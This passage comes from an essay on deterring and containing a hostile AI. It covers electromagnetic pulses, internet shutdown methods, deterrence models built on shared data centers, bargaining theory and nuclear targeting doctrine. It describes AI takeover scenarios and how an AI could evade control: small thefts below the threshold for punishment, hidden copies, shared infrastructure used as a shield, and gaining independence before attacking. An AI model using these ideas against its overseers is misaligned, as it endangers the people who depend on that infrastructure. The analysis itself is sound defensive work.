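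The damage would also be patchy. In an example from CSIS, three people are standing together, and one person's phone keeps working, another's needs a restart and the third's never fully recovers. Two identical devices a few meters apart can be affected differently because they face different directions. Vermeer thinks no one can know the overall effect without setting off a pulse, so defenders could not be sure in advance that the attack would work.

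A high-altitude burst kills nobody directly, but people would die from losing electricity, and neither source estimates how many. CSIS quotes a US congressional commission that warned in 2008 that many people in cities and suburbs might eventually die for lack of basic necessities. The Iberian figures are of little use for estimating these deaths because operators there could switch undamaged equipment back on. Bursts at greater heights also leave radiation around the Earth that can shorten the lives of satellites for years, and people might need those satellites to coordinate after losing their ground networks.

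Acting globally could also start a nuclear war, because the United States would have to explode warheads over other countries and cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer warns that without prior communication and a credible signal of intent, this would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and nuclear-armed governments might respond in kind. CSIS argues that a high-altitude burst may carry less risk of large-scale escalation than an explosion on the ground, but it is mostly discussing one state using such a weapon against another's electronics or satellites. Its argument is little reassurance when a hundred or more warheads are involved, especially to a government with minutes to decide what they are for.

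Defenders would need far fewer weapons if they knew which sites the AI was using. Vermeer points out that they could then probably cut the power to those sites instead.

### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer's other broad option is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot copy itself to new machines or coordinate its existing copies. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks and has almost no central points of control. He considers disrupting routing, domain names and the places where networks physically connect, but doubts that any of these disruptions would be complete.

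Each network on the internet announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and traffic follows those announcements. If the large companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To cause this, the US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse such an unusual change or filter it out. An AI that already controlled machines in many smaller networks might set up its own routes between them.

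The domain name system looks easier to reach. Twelve organizations operate the root servers, which sit at the top of the directory. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). If the root servers were shut down, most lookups would fail only after about a day, because many other servers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer remarks that the system "is a solution to a human problem", so losing it would hurt people. They would have to know a bank's numerical address to reach its website, while an AI can simply store the addresses it needs.

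The last method is to disconnect internet exchange points and undersea cables. Networks exchange traffic at more than a thousand physical sites, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Traffic is heavily concentrated, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of it. The rest could still travel over satellites, domestic lines and the private cables that large technology companies own. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. Slower connections would still hamper an AI that had to move large files, such as a copy of its own weights, but it could coordinate its existing copies with short messages.

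All of this would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the running copies without using the internet to organize the search.

Shutting down the internet would cut people off from many services they depend on. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among those that now rely on it, and he expects massive economic harm from an unprepared shutdown. He doesn't estimate the financial losses or deaths, and past accidents offer no good basis for an estimate. The AWS outage affected one company's services, mainly in one region, and many people could switch to alternatives because the rest of the internet kept working. In a global shutdown, those alternatives would fail too. But a shutdown that leaves the hardware intact can be reversed, which is a considerable advantage over an electromagnetic pulse.

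### When a strike hurts people more than the AI

One of Vermeer's conditions for an electromagnetic-pulse attack is that it must harm the AI's ability to achieve its objectives more than it harms humanity's efforts to survive. People would also have to know this beforehand, taking into account their ability to respond to whatever the AI does next.

An attack on an AI that threatens to kill everyone can still fail this test, because it can make people less likely to survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have a 40% chance of surviving if they fight the AI by ordinary means. A pulse destroys half of the AI's computing power, but it also destroys most of the computers, telephones and power stations that people were using against it. The AI remains an existential threat, and people's chance of survival falls to 25%. A threat this large can justify terrible losses if accepting them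 improves the chance of survival, but this attack reduces it.

Recovery matters as much as the initial damage. Vermeer mentions an AI that restores itself from backups or relies on shielded robots that the pulse barely damages. If it recovers within a week while cities lose power for a year, it gains an advantage over people even if it lost more on the first day. He also assumes an AI this dangerous could survive without human maintainers, so it would not need to wait for people to repair the grid.

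An AI that still relied on human technicians and power-station staff would suffer more from a general collapse, so an attack on it would pass the test more easily. But people could do more to such an AI by milder means, such as refusing to maintain its machines or closing its accounts. The broadest attacks may therefore be most likely to succeed when milder means would also be more effective. This is only a tendency, because an AI could depend on people and still have copies that nobody can find.

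Vermeer did not write the test for smaller strikes, but it applies to them too. Suppose the shared data center holds the AI's only copy. If the building is destroyed, the city loses its hospital records and many of its card payments, and some patients may die, but the AI is gone and people elsewhere keep nearly all their ability to respond. The strike easily passes the test, though there may be other objections to it. If the AI also has copies at nine other similar sites, the same strike harms the city just as much but removes only a tenth of the AI's computing power. The defenders could strike all ten sites, but that would probably do more than ten times as much harm to people, because the strikes might also destroy the backups that hospitals keep at a second site.

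## How shared assets weaken threats on both sides

A simple model shows how much a threat to strike the AI weakens when the strike would also harm people. The model uses the ordinary idea that deterrence depends on expected losses, but it does not come from published work on AI.

### A model of the threat

Suppose the AI is considering a hostile act, such as breaking into the control systems of the regional grid, from which it would gain G. The defenders threaten to strike its assets if it attacks, and it would lose L in a strike. The strike would also harm people by H and benefit them by B, which covers whatever a strike could still achieve once the act has begun, such as ending the attack or preventing the next one. The defenders strike only if B is greater than H. The AI can estimate H by finding out who else uses the building, but it has to guess B, which depends on how dangerous people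 think the AI is. Let q be the AI's probability that B exceeds H, and therefore that the defenders strike. It expects to lose qL by attacking, so the threat deters it when qL > G.

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 30, L is 100, and the AI considers every value of B between 0 and 100 equally likely. If the AI keeps its servers in its own buildings, H, the harm a strike would do to people, might be only 10. B then exceeds H nine times out of ten, so q is 0.9. The expected loss is 90, well above G, so the AI has good reason not to attack. If the same servers are in the shared data center, H might be 80. Now q is 0.2 and the expected loss is 20, which is less than G, so the AI expects to gain from attacking, even though the defenders have the same weapon and the AI would lose just as much if they used it.

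The AI holds back only if it believes the chance of a strike is at least 30%, which here requires H to be below 70. Adding tenants to a building therefore doesn't change the AI's decision until H reaches 70, when deterrence fails all at once.

The defenders may do better by threatening only the separable assets. Striking those would cause a harm to people of 10. If 40 of the AI's 100 units are separable, its expected loss is 0.9 × 40, or 36, and deterrence holds. If only 30 are separable, the expected loss is 27 and deterrence fails. A smaller strike might also do less good and less harm, but neither result changes if B and H both shrink in proportion to the strike's size. With 40 units, for example, B would lie between 0 and 40 and H would be 4, so B would still exceed H nine times out of ten.

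| What the defenders threaten | Harm to people (H) | Chance of a strike (q) | AI's loss in a strike (L) | Expected loss (qL) | Above G = 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in the AI's own buildings | 10 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | Yes |
| Everything, in the shared data center | 80 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | No |
| 40 separable units | 10 | 0.9 | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| 30 separable units | 10 | 0.9 | 30 | 27 | No |

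In this example, the defenders gain nothing by also threatening the remaining 60 units. With the scaled numbers, they could disable the 40 separable units at a harm of 4. Destroying the rest would then do the other 76 units of harm for 60% of the benefit, which is at most 60. They would never do this, and the AI can work that out. Schelling remarks that "certain options are an embarrassment" to a country making a threat, because the opponent expects it to take them in an emergency. A selective strike is such an option, but it is still worth having here because it raises the expected loss from 20 to 36.

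The model also assumes that the defenders will not strike the AI unless it attacks. If the AI expects them to strike anyway with probability r, only the difference between the two probabilities gives it a reason to hold back, and the condition becomes (q − r)L > G. An AI in its own buildings is an easy target, so people who fear it may be tempted to destroy it before it does anything. If r rises above 0.6, the threat against those buildings no longer deters the AI, even though a strike after an attack is almost certain. An AI in the shared data center has less reason to fear an unprovoked strike. Sharing therefore provides some of the reassurance needed for deterrence, but in this example it weakens the threat too much for the reassurance to help.

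### Attacks too small to punish

B also depends on the size of the attack, because stopping a month-long blackout is worth more to people than stopping the theft of some computing time. Suppose such a theft gains the AI 3, and the AI thinks any value of B between 0 and 20 is equally likely. If the AI runs in its own buildings, H is 10 and q is 0.5, so it would risk an expected loss of 50 to gain 3. If it runs in the shared data center, H is 80 and a strike would never be worthwhile, so the AI can steal without fear of one. Ten thefts would gain it as much as the single large attack.

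Schelling calls this approach salami tactics and illustrates it with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling argues that most commitments have a threshold below which they do not operate, and that nobody knows exactly where it is. An opponent can look for it with small trespasses and claim they were accidents if he meets resistance. Schelling was writing about border crossings and stopped convoys, but an AI could use the same excuse more convincingly, because software often does unintended things.

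The defenders could judge the thefts together. A strike does not undo earlier thefts, so those do not count toward B. But the tenth theft may convince people that a hundred more are coming, and preventing those does count. An AI that steals slowly enough might keep people from expecting so many. Schelling also thinks a country can make loopholes less inviting by occasionally reacting when it does not have to. It is hard to recommend this to defenders if their reaction would destroy a hospital's records.

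Small penalties are more practical. Schelling observes that landlords rarely evict tenants by force when they can turn off the water and electricity and wait. Cutting the shared data center's electricity would hurt the other tenants, but the owner could refuse to rent the AI more servers or leave its failed ones unrepaired. Such a penalty would do people almost no harm, so the AI has little reason to doubt that the owner would impose it, and it may outweigh a gain of 3.

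### Why nuclear threats could work

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with retaliation that would have been ruinous for both, and neither attacked the other's homeland. Nobody can be sure how much the threats contributed to this. Even if they contributed a great deal, a hospital's records could still make a threat against an AI fail, because the two cases differ in ways that matter to the model.

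One difference between the superpowers and the AI is the size of L. Deterrence requires q > G/L, so in the running example the AI has to believe there is a 30% chance of a strike. A government that could lose its whole society has a far larger L. If L were 10,000 and G were still 30, a 0.3% chance would be enough, so the superpowers could deter each other with threats that both thought very unlikely to be carried out. An AI would be in a similar position if one building held everything it cared about. If it has copies elsewhere, it has less to lose, so the defenders need a higher probability of a strike, and sharing the infrastructure makes that hard to reach.

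The cases also differ in how much the defender still has to lose when it decides whether to retaliate. A full-scale nuclear attack would have lowered H by destroying much of what its victim could lose by retaliating. American threats to retaliate on behalf of allies were harder to believe because American cities would still have been standing when the president had to decide. The shared data center is usually more like the defense of allies, since the hospital is still running when the defenders learn of an intrusion elsewhere. But if the AI itself blacked out the city and shut down the hospital, it would remove part of its own protection. If that lowered H from 80 to 40, q would rise to 0.6 and the expected loss to 60.

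The best-known answer to the objection is that the defenders could bind themselves to strike, which would make q equal to 1 whatever H was. Schelling argues that a country would not even be crazy to arrange things so that it had to carry out a ruinous threat, provided its opponent understood the consequences and could control itself, because then the country would never have to carry it out. But it is hard to make the opponent believe that the country is bound. Schelling thought the Soviets would expect the Americans to reconsider and give them what his children called "one more chance".

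Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests making a threat believable by removing one's own way out, as an army does by burning the bridge behind it. The defenders could install a switch that automatically destroys the building's servers when monitoring software detects an attack. The AI would have to believe that nobody could disconnect the switch in time, though the hospital, the landlord and the payment company would all want to. Proof that the switch works might also show the AI how to disable it. Schelling describes the same dilemma for a country with a new weapon, which may have to demonstrate the weapon to be believed but risks helping the enemy prepare a defense. Whether people may rightly make such a threat is a question for just-war ethics.

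A less extreme commitment is to threaten only a chance of punishment. Schelling analyzes a two-player game in which one player can punish the other only by hurting both. The opponent gets 0 for complying, 1 for defying the threat unpunished, and −X for defying it and being punished. Complying is the better choice only if the threatened probability exceeds 1/(1 + X). This is the condition q > G/L, with a gain G of 1 from defiance and a loss L of 1 + X from punishment. In Schelling's basic version of the game, raising the probability further does not make the threat more effective, but it increases the expected harm if the threat fails.

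Threats can fail because the threatener has misjudged the opponent. Schelling notes that the right threat will stop burglars who steal for money but not those who steal for fun. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the AI will attack no matter what people threaten. If the defenders are committed to striking the shared data center in response, the expected harm to people is 0.2 × 80, or 16 units. If they commit to only a 35% chance of a strike, the expected harm falls to 5.6 units. The smaller threat works just as well on an AI that can be deterred, because the AI's expected loss of 35 still exceeds its gain of 30.

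But someone has to act on the result of the lottery. If it came out in favor of a strike, the defenders would be comparing B with H again, and they could refuse. Schelling's hitchhiker example shows a way around this. A hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out the window. The driver never has to decide to crash, because driving that fast already risks a crash. The threat leaves something to chance, so the driver is also in danger until the hitchhiker complies.

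Defenders of the shared data center could create a similar risk with an automatic cutoff that depends on an unreliable intrusion detector. Suppose the cutoff would destroy the servers in 35% of attacks, but would also do so by mistake in 3.5% of the periods in which the AI behaved. People would then suffer an expected harm of 2.8 in each period without an attack. The false alarms also weaken deterrence, because the AI might be punished even if it behaves. Attacking therefore raises its expected loss by only 31.5, which is barely enough to deter it. If false alarms were twice as common, the increase would be 28, and the threat would fail.

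Schelling finds that threatening a fraction of a punishment has much the same effect as threatening all of it with a corresponding probability. This is roughly true for the AI, which expects to lose 35 units whether the defenders are certain to destroy 35 or have a 35% chance of destroying all 100. For people, the certain strike is much less harmful if those 35 units are separable. On the scaled numbers, it does 3.5 units of harm, while a 35% chance of losing the whole building has an expected harm of 28. Schelling allows for this when he notes that a smaller punishment need not reduce both sides' losses in proportion. The defenders have much less need of a clever commitment if they can make 35 of the AI's units separable.

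### What the AI would lose by its own attack

An AI that depends on the same infrastructure as people may damage itself by attacking, whether or not they strike back. Call this loss K. The threat then has to outweigh only what the AI would gain after this loss, so the condition becomes qL > G − K. In the shared data center, where qL is 20 and G is 30, any K above 10 restores restraint. If K is above 30, the AI would lose by attacking even if it were sure nobody would retaliate. This restraint does not require people to make a believable threat or identify the attacker, but the AI does have to understand what it depends on.

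An attack on the power grid is the clearest case. The AI would lose its servers once the building's diesel ran out, and its bookkeeping business might stop sooner because its customers would have no power either. K could easily be more than 10, but it would be much smaller if the outage were short or the AI had copies on another grid.

A plague would hurt the AI only through the loss of people it depends on. K would be very large for an AI that could not operate without them, and very small for one with capable robots, enough spare parts and no need for customers. The shared grid could therefore deter an AI from causing a blackout but not from killing the people who use the electricity.

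K also falls as the AI comes to need less human maintenance. Suppose it would now lose 25 by releasing a pathogen, mostly because nobody would be left to replace its failed disks. Together with an expected loss of 20 from a strike, this gives it ample reason not to attack. If robots take over the repairs and K falls to 5, the same attack becomes worthwhile, even though the defenders' threat and the building's tenants have not changed. An AI planning an attack would have reason to make itself independent first, and each step might look like an ordinary business decision to save on wages.

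The same dependence weakens the AI's threats. If it threatens to black out the city unless people give it more servers, people can doubt it, because the AI would lose K by carrying out the threat. Once they have refused, it may gain only a reputation for following through. Sharing a grid makes both sides' threats against the grid harder to believe. An AI that no longer needs people can still believably threaten a plague, so Christiano's asymmetry remains for that threat.

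The political scientist Joseph Nye makes a similar argument about governments and cyberattacks. He considers interdependence, which he calls entanglement, one of four ways to prevent such attacks, along with punishment, denial and norms. His term refers to the serious harm an attack would also do to the attacker (K), not the harm a strike would do to people (H). A shared building tends to raise both K and H.

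Nye gives the example of the Chinese military, which in 2009 urged its government to sell some of its large dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would be very costly for China, and the government sided with the bank. Nye thinks a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid would be similarly costly for China because the two economies depend on each other, whereas North Korea would have much less to lose. An AI that has just learned to maintain its own machines is moving closer to North Korea's position, because it has less to lose than before from damaging infrastructure it shares with people.

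Critics of the idea that trade brings peace point to the First World War, which economic ties did not prevent. Nye replies that most European leaders expected a short war with limited costs, and that some might have decided differently had they foreseen the result. If he is right, dependence restrains only those who estimate its costs correctly. He also discusses a more worrying case, Pearl Harbor, which Japan attacked partly because it feared that an American embargo would strangle it if it took no risks. Threatening to cut off an AI's electricity may likewise give it a reason to attack while it still has power.

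Richard Harknett, who debated Nye in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (2017), objects to cyber deterrence in general. In an interview, Fifth Domain's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017), he explains that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, whereas cyberspace is an environment of constant action. A letter published by NDU Press (2023) draws the practical conclusion that states should keep the initiative by anticipating how others will exploit their weaknesses and being ready to exploit others' weaknesses.

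This objection is strongest for small intrusions. They may fall below the threshold for a strike, and they usually do the attacker no damage, so neither H nor K helps the defenders. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved thousands of small actions over several days, fits Harknett's description better than it fits a model with one hostile act and one response. Harknett's point does not show that an attacker would ignore the damage from blacking out its own power supply, but it suggests that people should not rely on dependence to protect them from other attacks.

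Nye's examples also concern governments, which contain people with different interests. In 2009 the warning came from a bank responsible for the currency. A single AI may have no such internal opposition, but it could make the calculation itself, perhaps more accurately than a government in a crisis.

### What officials said they would disable

There is little evidence on how much harm officials would accept in order to stop an AI. The most relevant comes from four RAND exercises that used a scenario called Robot Insurgency, the first in spring 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). About 50 people took part in all, roughly a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. They played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

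In the game's first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Participants in every run wanted to shut down systems the agents might have infected. They thought it made sense, whoever was behind the attack, to isolate suspect data centers, strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure, and plan how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted to take the most vulnerable critical infrastructure offline before the agents could compromise it. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, and started from the government's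 standard list of critical sectors.

In every run they questioned whether the United States could shut down such systems on a wide scale. They preferred targeted shutdowns and wanted plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on residents. Once they knew AI agents were responsible, they looked for ways to counterattack, ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

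Smith and colleagues do not report that participants ruled out disabling any system or set a limit on the harm they would accept. The participants knew that emergency measures would have serious social and economic effects, and asked for estimates of how serious. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, which would lower H if people built them in time. In two runs, they disagreed about whether civilians should help. Some thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that people would destroy systems needed to end the crisis.

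In the model's terms, these players had not settled on a value for B or H. An AI that studied them might conclude that a strike on the shared data center was unlikely, because they preferred targeted measures, or that it was quite possible, because some had raised a far more destructive option. Their uncertainty could help deter an AI that dislikes risk. But mentioning a weapon in a two-hour game is very different from using it on one's own country, and the players did not have to decide how much harm to accept.

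The participants also wanted to contain and counterattack the AI rather than deter it, though they asked for ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis. They did want to understand the AI's motives and learn how to communicate with it, which any threat would require. The scenario probably encouraged them to favor containment and counterattack, since by the second turn the agents had already attacked and were not answering.

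### Bargaining over shared assets

The two sides could instead make a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to AIs with roughly human-level power. In the model, two sides can agree on how to divide some resources or fight for all of them, but war destroys part of the stock. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% of the original stock from fighting (0.5 × 80%). Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% to war.

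Goldstein does not model shared assets, but they are easy to add by raising d, the share that war destroys, because a war between sides that use the same power stations and data centers would destroy more. If d rises to 50%, each side expects only 0.25 from fighting, and both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.25 and 0.75. The range of acceptable deals is always as wide as d.

When war would destroy more, overconfidence is also less likely to prevent a deal. Goldstein's first cause of war is disagreement about who would win, which he thinks is especially likely here because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. If war destroys 20% of the prize, each side demands at least 56% of it, and no division can satisfy both. If war destroys 50%, each demands only 35%, and many divisions satisfy both. In this model, shared assets make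 peace easier. That seems to contradict the result that they weaken deterrence, but both results depend on who would suffer from the destruction. The bargaining model assumes that destruction reduces the prize for whoever wins, while in the shared data center most of the harm may fall on people.

The model can allow for this. If a war would destroy 60% of what people could win but only 10% of what the AI could win, and each side is equally likely to win, people expect 0.2 from fighting and the AI expects 0.45. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it could now give the AI as much as 0.8. Infrastructure that people need more than the AI does makes war less attractive to people without making it much less attractive to the AI, so it strengthens the AI's bargaining position.

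Changes in that position can cause a war by themselves. Goldstein argues that a side that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight early, because it cannot trust a growing rival to keep to today's terms. His argument is mainly about rising AI capabilities, but it also applies when the AI comes to depend less on people. If people expect the AI to stop needing their technicians in two years, they may want to attack while K is still high. If the AI expects this, it may attack first.

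Goldstein points out that AI data centers may be inside human cities, so there may be no obvious way to attack them without killing large numbers of civilians. He is mainly concerned that this removes the limits that keep wars between people from becoming total. Human armies can spare each other's cities because each side has cities to lose. An AI may have no civilians, towns or clear borders, so people have nothing equivalent to spare in return.

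As one remedy, he suggests creating such limits deliberately, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests a published list of prices, an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which might match each human city with a particular cluster of AI computers. The list would deter an AI from attacking a city only if people were willing to destroy the matching cluster, and they would be much less willing if that cluster stood in another of their cities.

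Goldstein also proposes more trade between people and AIs, to make peace more valuable to both. Moving the AI's machines to its own territory would lower H, and trade would raise K, so the two proposals could work well together. With H at 10 and K at 15, the AI in the running example would expect to gain 30 and lose 105 by attacking. But trade also makes people depend on the AI, which would raise H again. Even a strike on an isolated site in Antarctica would stop any payrolls that the AI ran.

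## Counterforce and countervalue when the target is an AI

In the price list that Goldstein borrows from Szilard, a cluster of AI computers is the counterpart of a city, something its owner would hate to lose. But an AI might be directing an attack from the same cluster, which would make the cluster more like a missile base. Nuclear strategists based much of their thinking on the difference between these two kinds of target, partly because they hoped the distinction would save cities.

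### Where the distinction came from

In the 1950s the United States planned to fight a major nuclear war with one enormous strike on Soviet bases and cities together. Strategists who disliked this plan separated counterforce from countervalue targeting so that a president could choose one without the other. Kristensen, in *Falling Short of Prague*, explains that counterforce requires more and better weapons because it has to threaten the most difficult targets. It also works best early, because a missile destroyed in its silo does not have to be intercepted. He quotes the US command in charge of nuclear forces, which in 2002 called counterforce "preemptive, or offensively reactive".

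Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, made the distinction famous in a June 1962 commencement address at the University of Michigan. If Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, he argued, the goal should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". He hoped this would give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American cities, since it would still have cities to lose. The Air & Space Forces Association, which reprinted the address in 2011 as *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*, reports that the speech caused an uproar and that McNamara soon played the idea down. He later put more weight on assured destruction, the ability to ruin Soviet society even after absorbing a first strike.

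People often objected to "no cities" because many bomber bases, ports and command posts stood in or near cities, and the weapons of the time were too crude to hit these targets and spare the cities. Sagan and Weiner (2021) give the example of the Polaris A-1, a missile with a 600-kiloton warhead that the United States put on submarines in 1960. Half the time, it would have landed more than 1.1 miles from its target.

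Even an attack on isolated targets could kill many civilians. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, considered a Soviet attack aimed only at American nuclear forces, with no intent to kill civilians. It estimated between 1 million and 20 million early deaths, mostly from fallout. The range is so wide because the result depends on the wind, how many people take shelter in time, and how many warheads explode at ground level, which throws up far more radioactive dust.

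Weapons have improved a great deal since then. Sagan and Weiner report that the newest version of the American B61 bomb lands within 100 feet of its target at least half the time, and that its crew can reportedly set it to 2% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This accuracy partly answers the old objection when a base is a few miles from a city, but it doesn't help when the military and civilian targets are the same building.

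### What the United States says it will target

The clearest American promise is in the Obama administration's 2013 summary of its guidance for using nuclear weapons, which stated that the United States "will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects". The guidance also required significant counterforce capabilities and rejected both countervalue targeting and minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only enough weapons to retaliate. According to *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022), the first Trump administration kept these positions.

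The Biden administration mostly did the same. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) again keeps counterforce, "does not rely on" countervalue, and requires every plan to follow the law of war, but it leaves out the 2013 promise. In *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, Mount and Kristensen (2024) think the department was probably just shortening the text. They also point out that a 2022 version had already dropped the words "civilian objects". That omission would matter more for a data center than for most targets, because a data center is an object and may have hardly anyone inside.

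It is unclear whether any of this changes the targets. Kristensen reads the 2013 promise as ruling out attacks on cities unless they contain very important military targets, and he thinks American plans probably still covered Moscow and Beijing because they contain such targets. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a think tank that favors strong nuclear forces, argues that American strategy has deliberately tried to avoid cities since the mid-1970s, and cites a 1974 directive that called for limited options. If so, the promise mostly described existing practice.

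On the other side, Sagan and Weiner quote General Robert Kehler, who commanded US nuclear forces in 2013. He wrote that the guidance led his command to develop tactics that reduce collateral harm and to expand non-nuclear alternatives. These accounts are compatible, since a promise can change how planners would attack a target without taking that target off the list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* explains that governments publish very little about their strike plans or the assumptions behind them, so outsiders have little chance of settling the matter.

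American officials are now revising the guidance again. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, previewed a review that will recommend more limited nuclear options, which probably means more short-range weapons with smaller warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), the policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons is to stay the same. Colby objects that the large options might cause a catastrophe out of proportion to the dispute or, more plausibly, that the country's leaders would refuse to use them. In the deterrence model above, this means H is so much larger than B that q is close to zero.

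Supporters of a larger arsenal disagree. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports their view that a small threat is credible only if the country making it would also win at the next level of violence, because otherwise the opponent can respond to a limited strike with something worse. The association describes both approaches as untested.

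### Force and value in the same machine

These strategists had governments in mind, so applying their distinction to an AI is an extrapolation. In the running example, the AI's force is the servers it uses to break into the regional grid. Another AI might attack with drones or the equipment in a biology laboratory. What an AI values depends on its goals, and may include computing power, copies of itself, or something it produces, such as paperclips.

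American planners could safely assume that Soviet leaders cared about Moscow. Defenders may not know what an AI wants, so the safest guess is that it values computing power and money, which help with almost any goal. But an AI that values these only as means will give them up whenever it expects to gain more from attacking than it loses, a calculation that a government would rarely apply to its own population.

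The bigger difficulty is that computers are general-purpose. A missile silo has no civilian use and a car factory is not a weapon, but the same server can break into a utility and do a client's bookkeeping, possibly at the same time. Destroying it is therefore both a counterforce and a countervalue strike.

McNamara's plan needed counterforce and countervalue targets to be separate, so that the Soviet Union would still have something to lose after a strike on its forces. Suppose an AI has 100 interchangeable servers and needs 20 of them to keep up its intrusion into the grid. If the defenders destroy those 20, the AI moves the work to 20 others and carries on after a short pause. To stop the intrusion for good, the defenders must destroy at least 81 servers, leaving fewer than 20 running. By then they have destroyed most of what they could have threatened, and the AI has little reason left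 to hold back.

The overlap also makes smaller threats harder to interpret. If the defenders seize ten servers as a penalty for a minor theft, the AI loses some of its ability to fight as well as something it values, so it cannot easily tell whether the seizure is a fine or the first step in disarming it. If it suspects it is being disarmed, it has a reason to attack while it still can. American strategists worried about the same pressure in a crisis between two countries with vulnerable missiles, but there, trade penalties and frozen bank accounts left the missiles alone.

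The distinction still works for some things an AI owns, such as a workshop full of armed drones, which is mostly force, or a warehouse of finished paperclips, which is only value. A copy of the AI's weights on a disconnected disk is harder to classify, because it can't attack anyone until somebody loads it onto a server. Nuclear targeting had a milder version of this problem. The Department of Defense wants American plans "first and foremost" to threaten what adversaries value most, while not relying on countervalue targeting. Those aims are compatible if some governments value their armies and their hold on power more than their cities, but then the same targets are both force and value.

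### Whether people depend on the target

The defenders will often find it more useful to ask whether people need the target. The answer doesn't depend on what the target does for the AI, so the two distinctions together give four kinds of target. All four could exist in or around the shared data center.

| | Shared: people depend on it | Separable: people hardly depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Force: the AI attacks with it** | The payment company's machines, which the AI has taken over and uses to break into the grid | Virtual machines that the AI rents for the same purpose and the provider can stop one by one |
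| **Value: the AI wants to keep it** | The bookkeeping business, which runs the payroll of several hundred firms | Spare chips that the AI has bought and stored in a warehouse |

An asset can belong to both rows, for the reasons above. Its column depends partly on the weapon, because the provider can single out the rented virtual machines and a missile cannot.

A strike on anything in the shared column has the effect of a countervalue strike on people, whatever its aim. A hostile state that wanted to hurt the city might well destroy the payment company's machines, because thousands of people would then be unable to buy food. If the defenders destroy the same machines to stop the AI, the same people can't buy food. The defenders' intention may matter a great deal legally and morally, but it doesn't reduce the harm.

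It also matters whose civilians a strike would kill. The people living near a Soviet missile base were Soviet citizens, so their deaths would have added to Soviet leaders' losses and strengthened the threat. The theologian Paul Ramsey defended a deterrent that drew on this effect, while Sagan and Weiner object that harm strategists count on for deterrence "is no longer collateral". The defenders of the shared data center can't draw on it, because the hospital's patients are their own people and an AI that doesn't care about patients loses nothing extra when they die. Collateral harm therefore leaves L, the AI's own loss, unchanged and lowers q, the chance that anyone carries out the strike.

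The row still affects what a strike could achieve. Destroying the payment company's machines might end the attack on the grid. Destroying the bookkeeping business during the attack probably would not, although the lost income might slow the AI down later. Suppose either strike would do people 80 units of harm. On the earlier model's numbers, the AI expects a strike on the payment machines with a probability of 0.2. If the benefit of destroying the bookkeeping business can't exceed 20, the probability of that strike is zero, and a threat to carry it out is empty. The spare chips are a much better target for a threat. Destroying them might also bring a benefit of no more than 20, but if it does people only 2 units of harm, the AI should expect the strike with a probability of 0.9.

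Given these numbers, the defenders would probably first stop the separable machines that take part in the attack and threaten the separable assets that the AI wants to keep. They would strike shared machines only to end an attack that was doing more harm than the strike would, and they would have almost no reason to touch shared assets that play no part in the attack.

The argument of Colby's opponents exposes a weakness in this plan. An AI that has lost everything in the right-hand column still has everything in the left-hand column, and it can retaliate from those machines, which the defenders are reluctant to strike. The earlier model left out this retaliation. If a strike on 40 separable units would do people 4 units of harm directly and provoke retaliation that does them another 30 on average, the defenders should count H as 34. They may then hesitate to strike even the chips in the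 warehouse. The threat works best when the separable assets include most of the AI's force, because losing them would leave the AI less able to retaliate.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea of keeping likely targets away from people already appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal about AI in which the opponents are governments. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state races to build an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. If the state succeeds, it may be able to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the AI and put everyone in danger. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and the fear of sabotage should keep states from racing.

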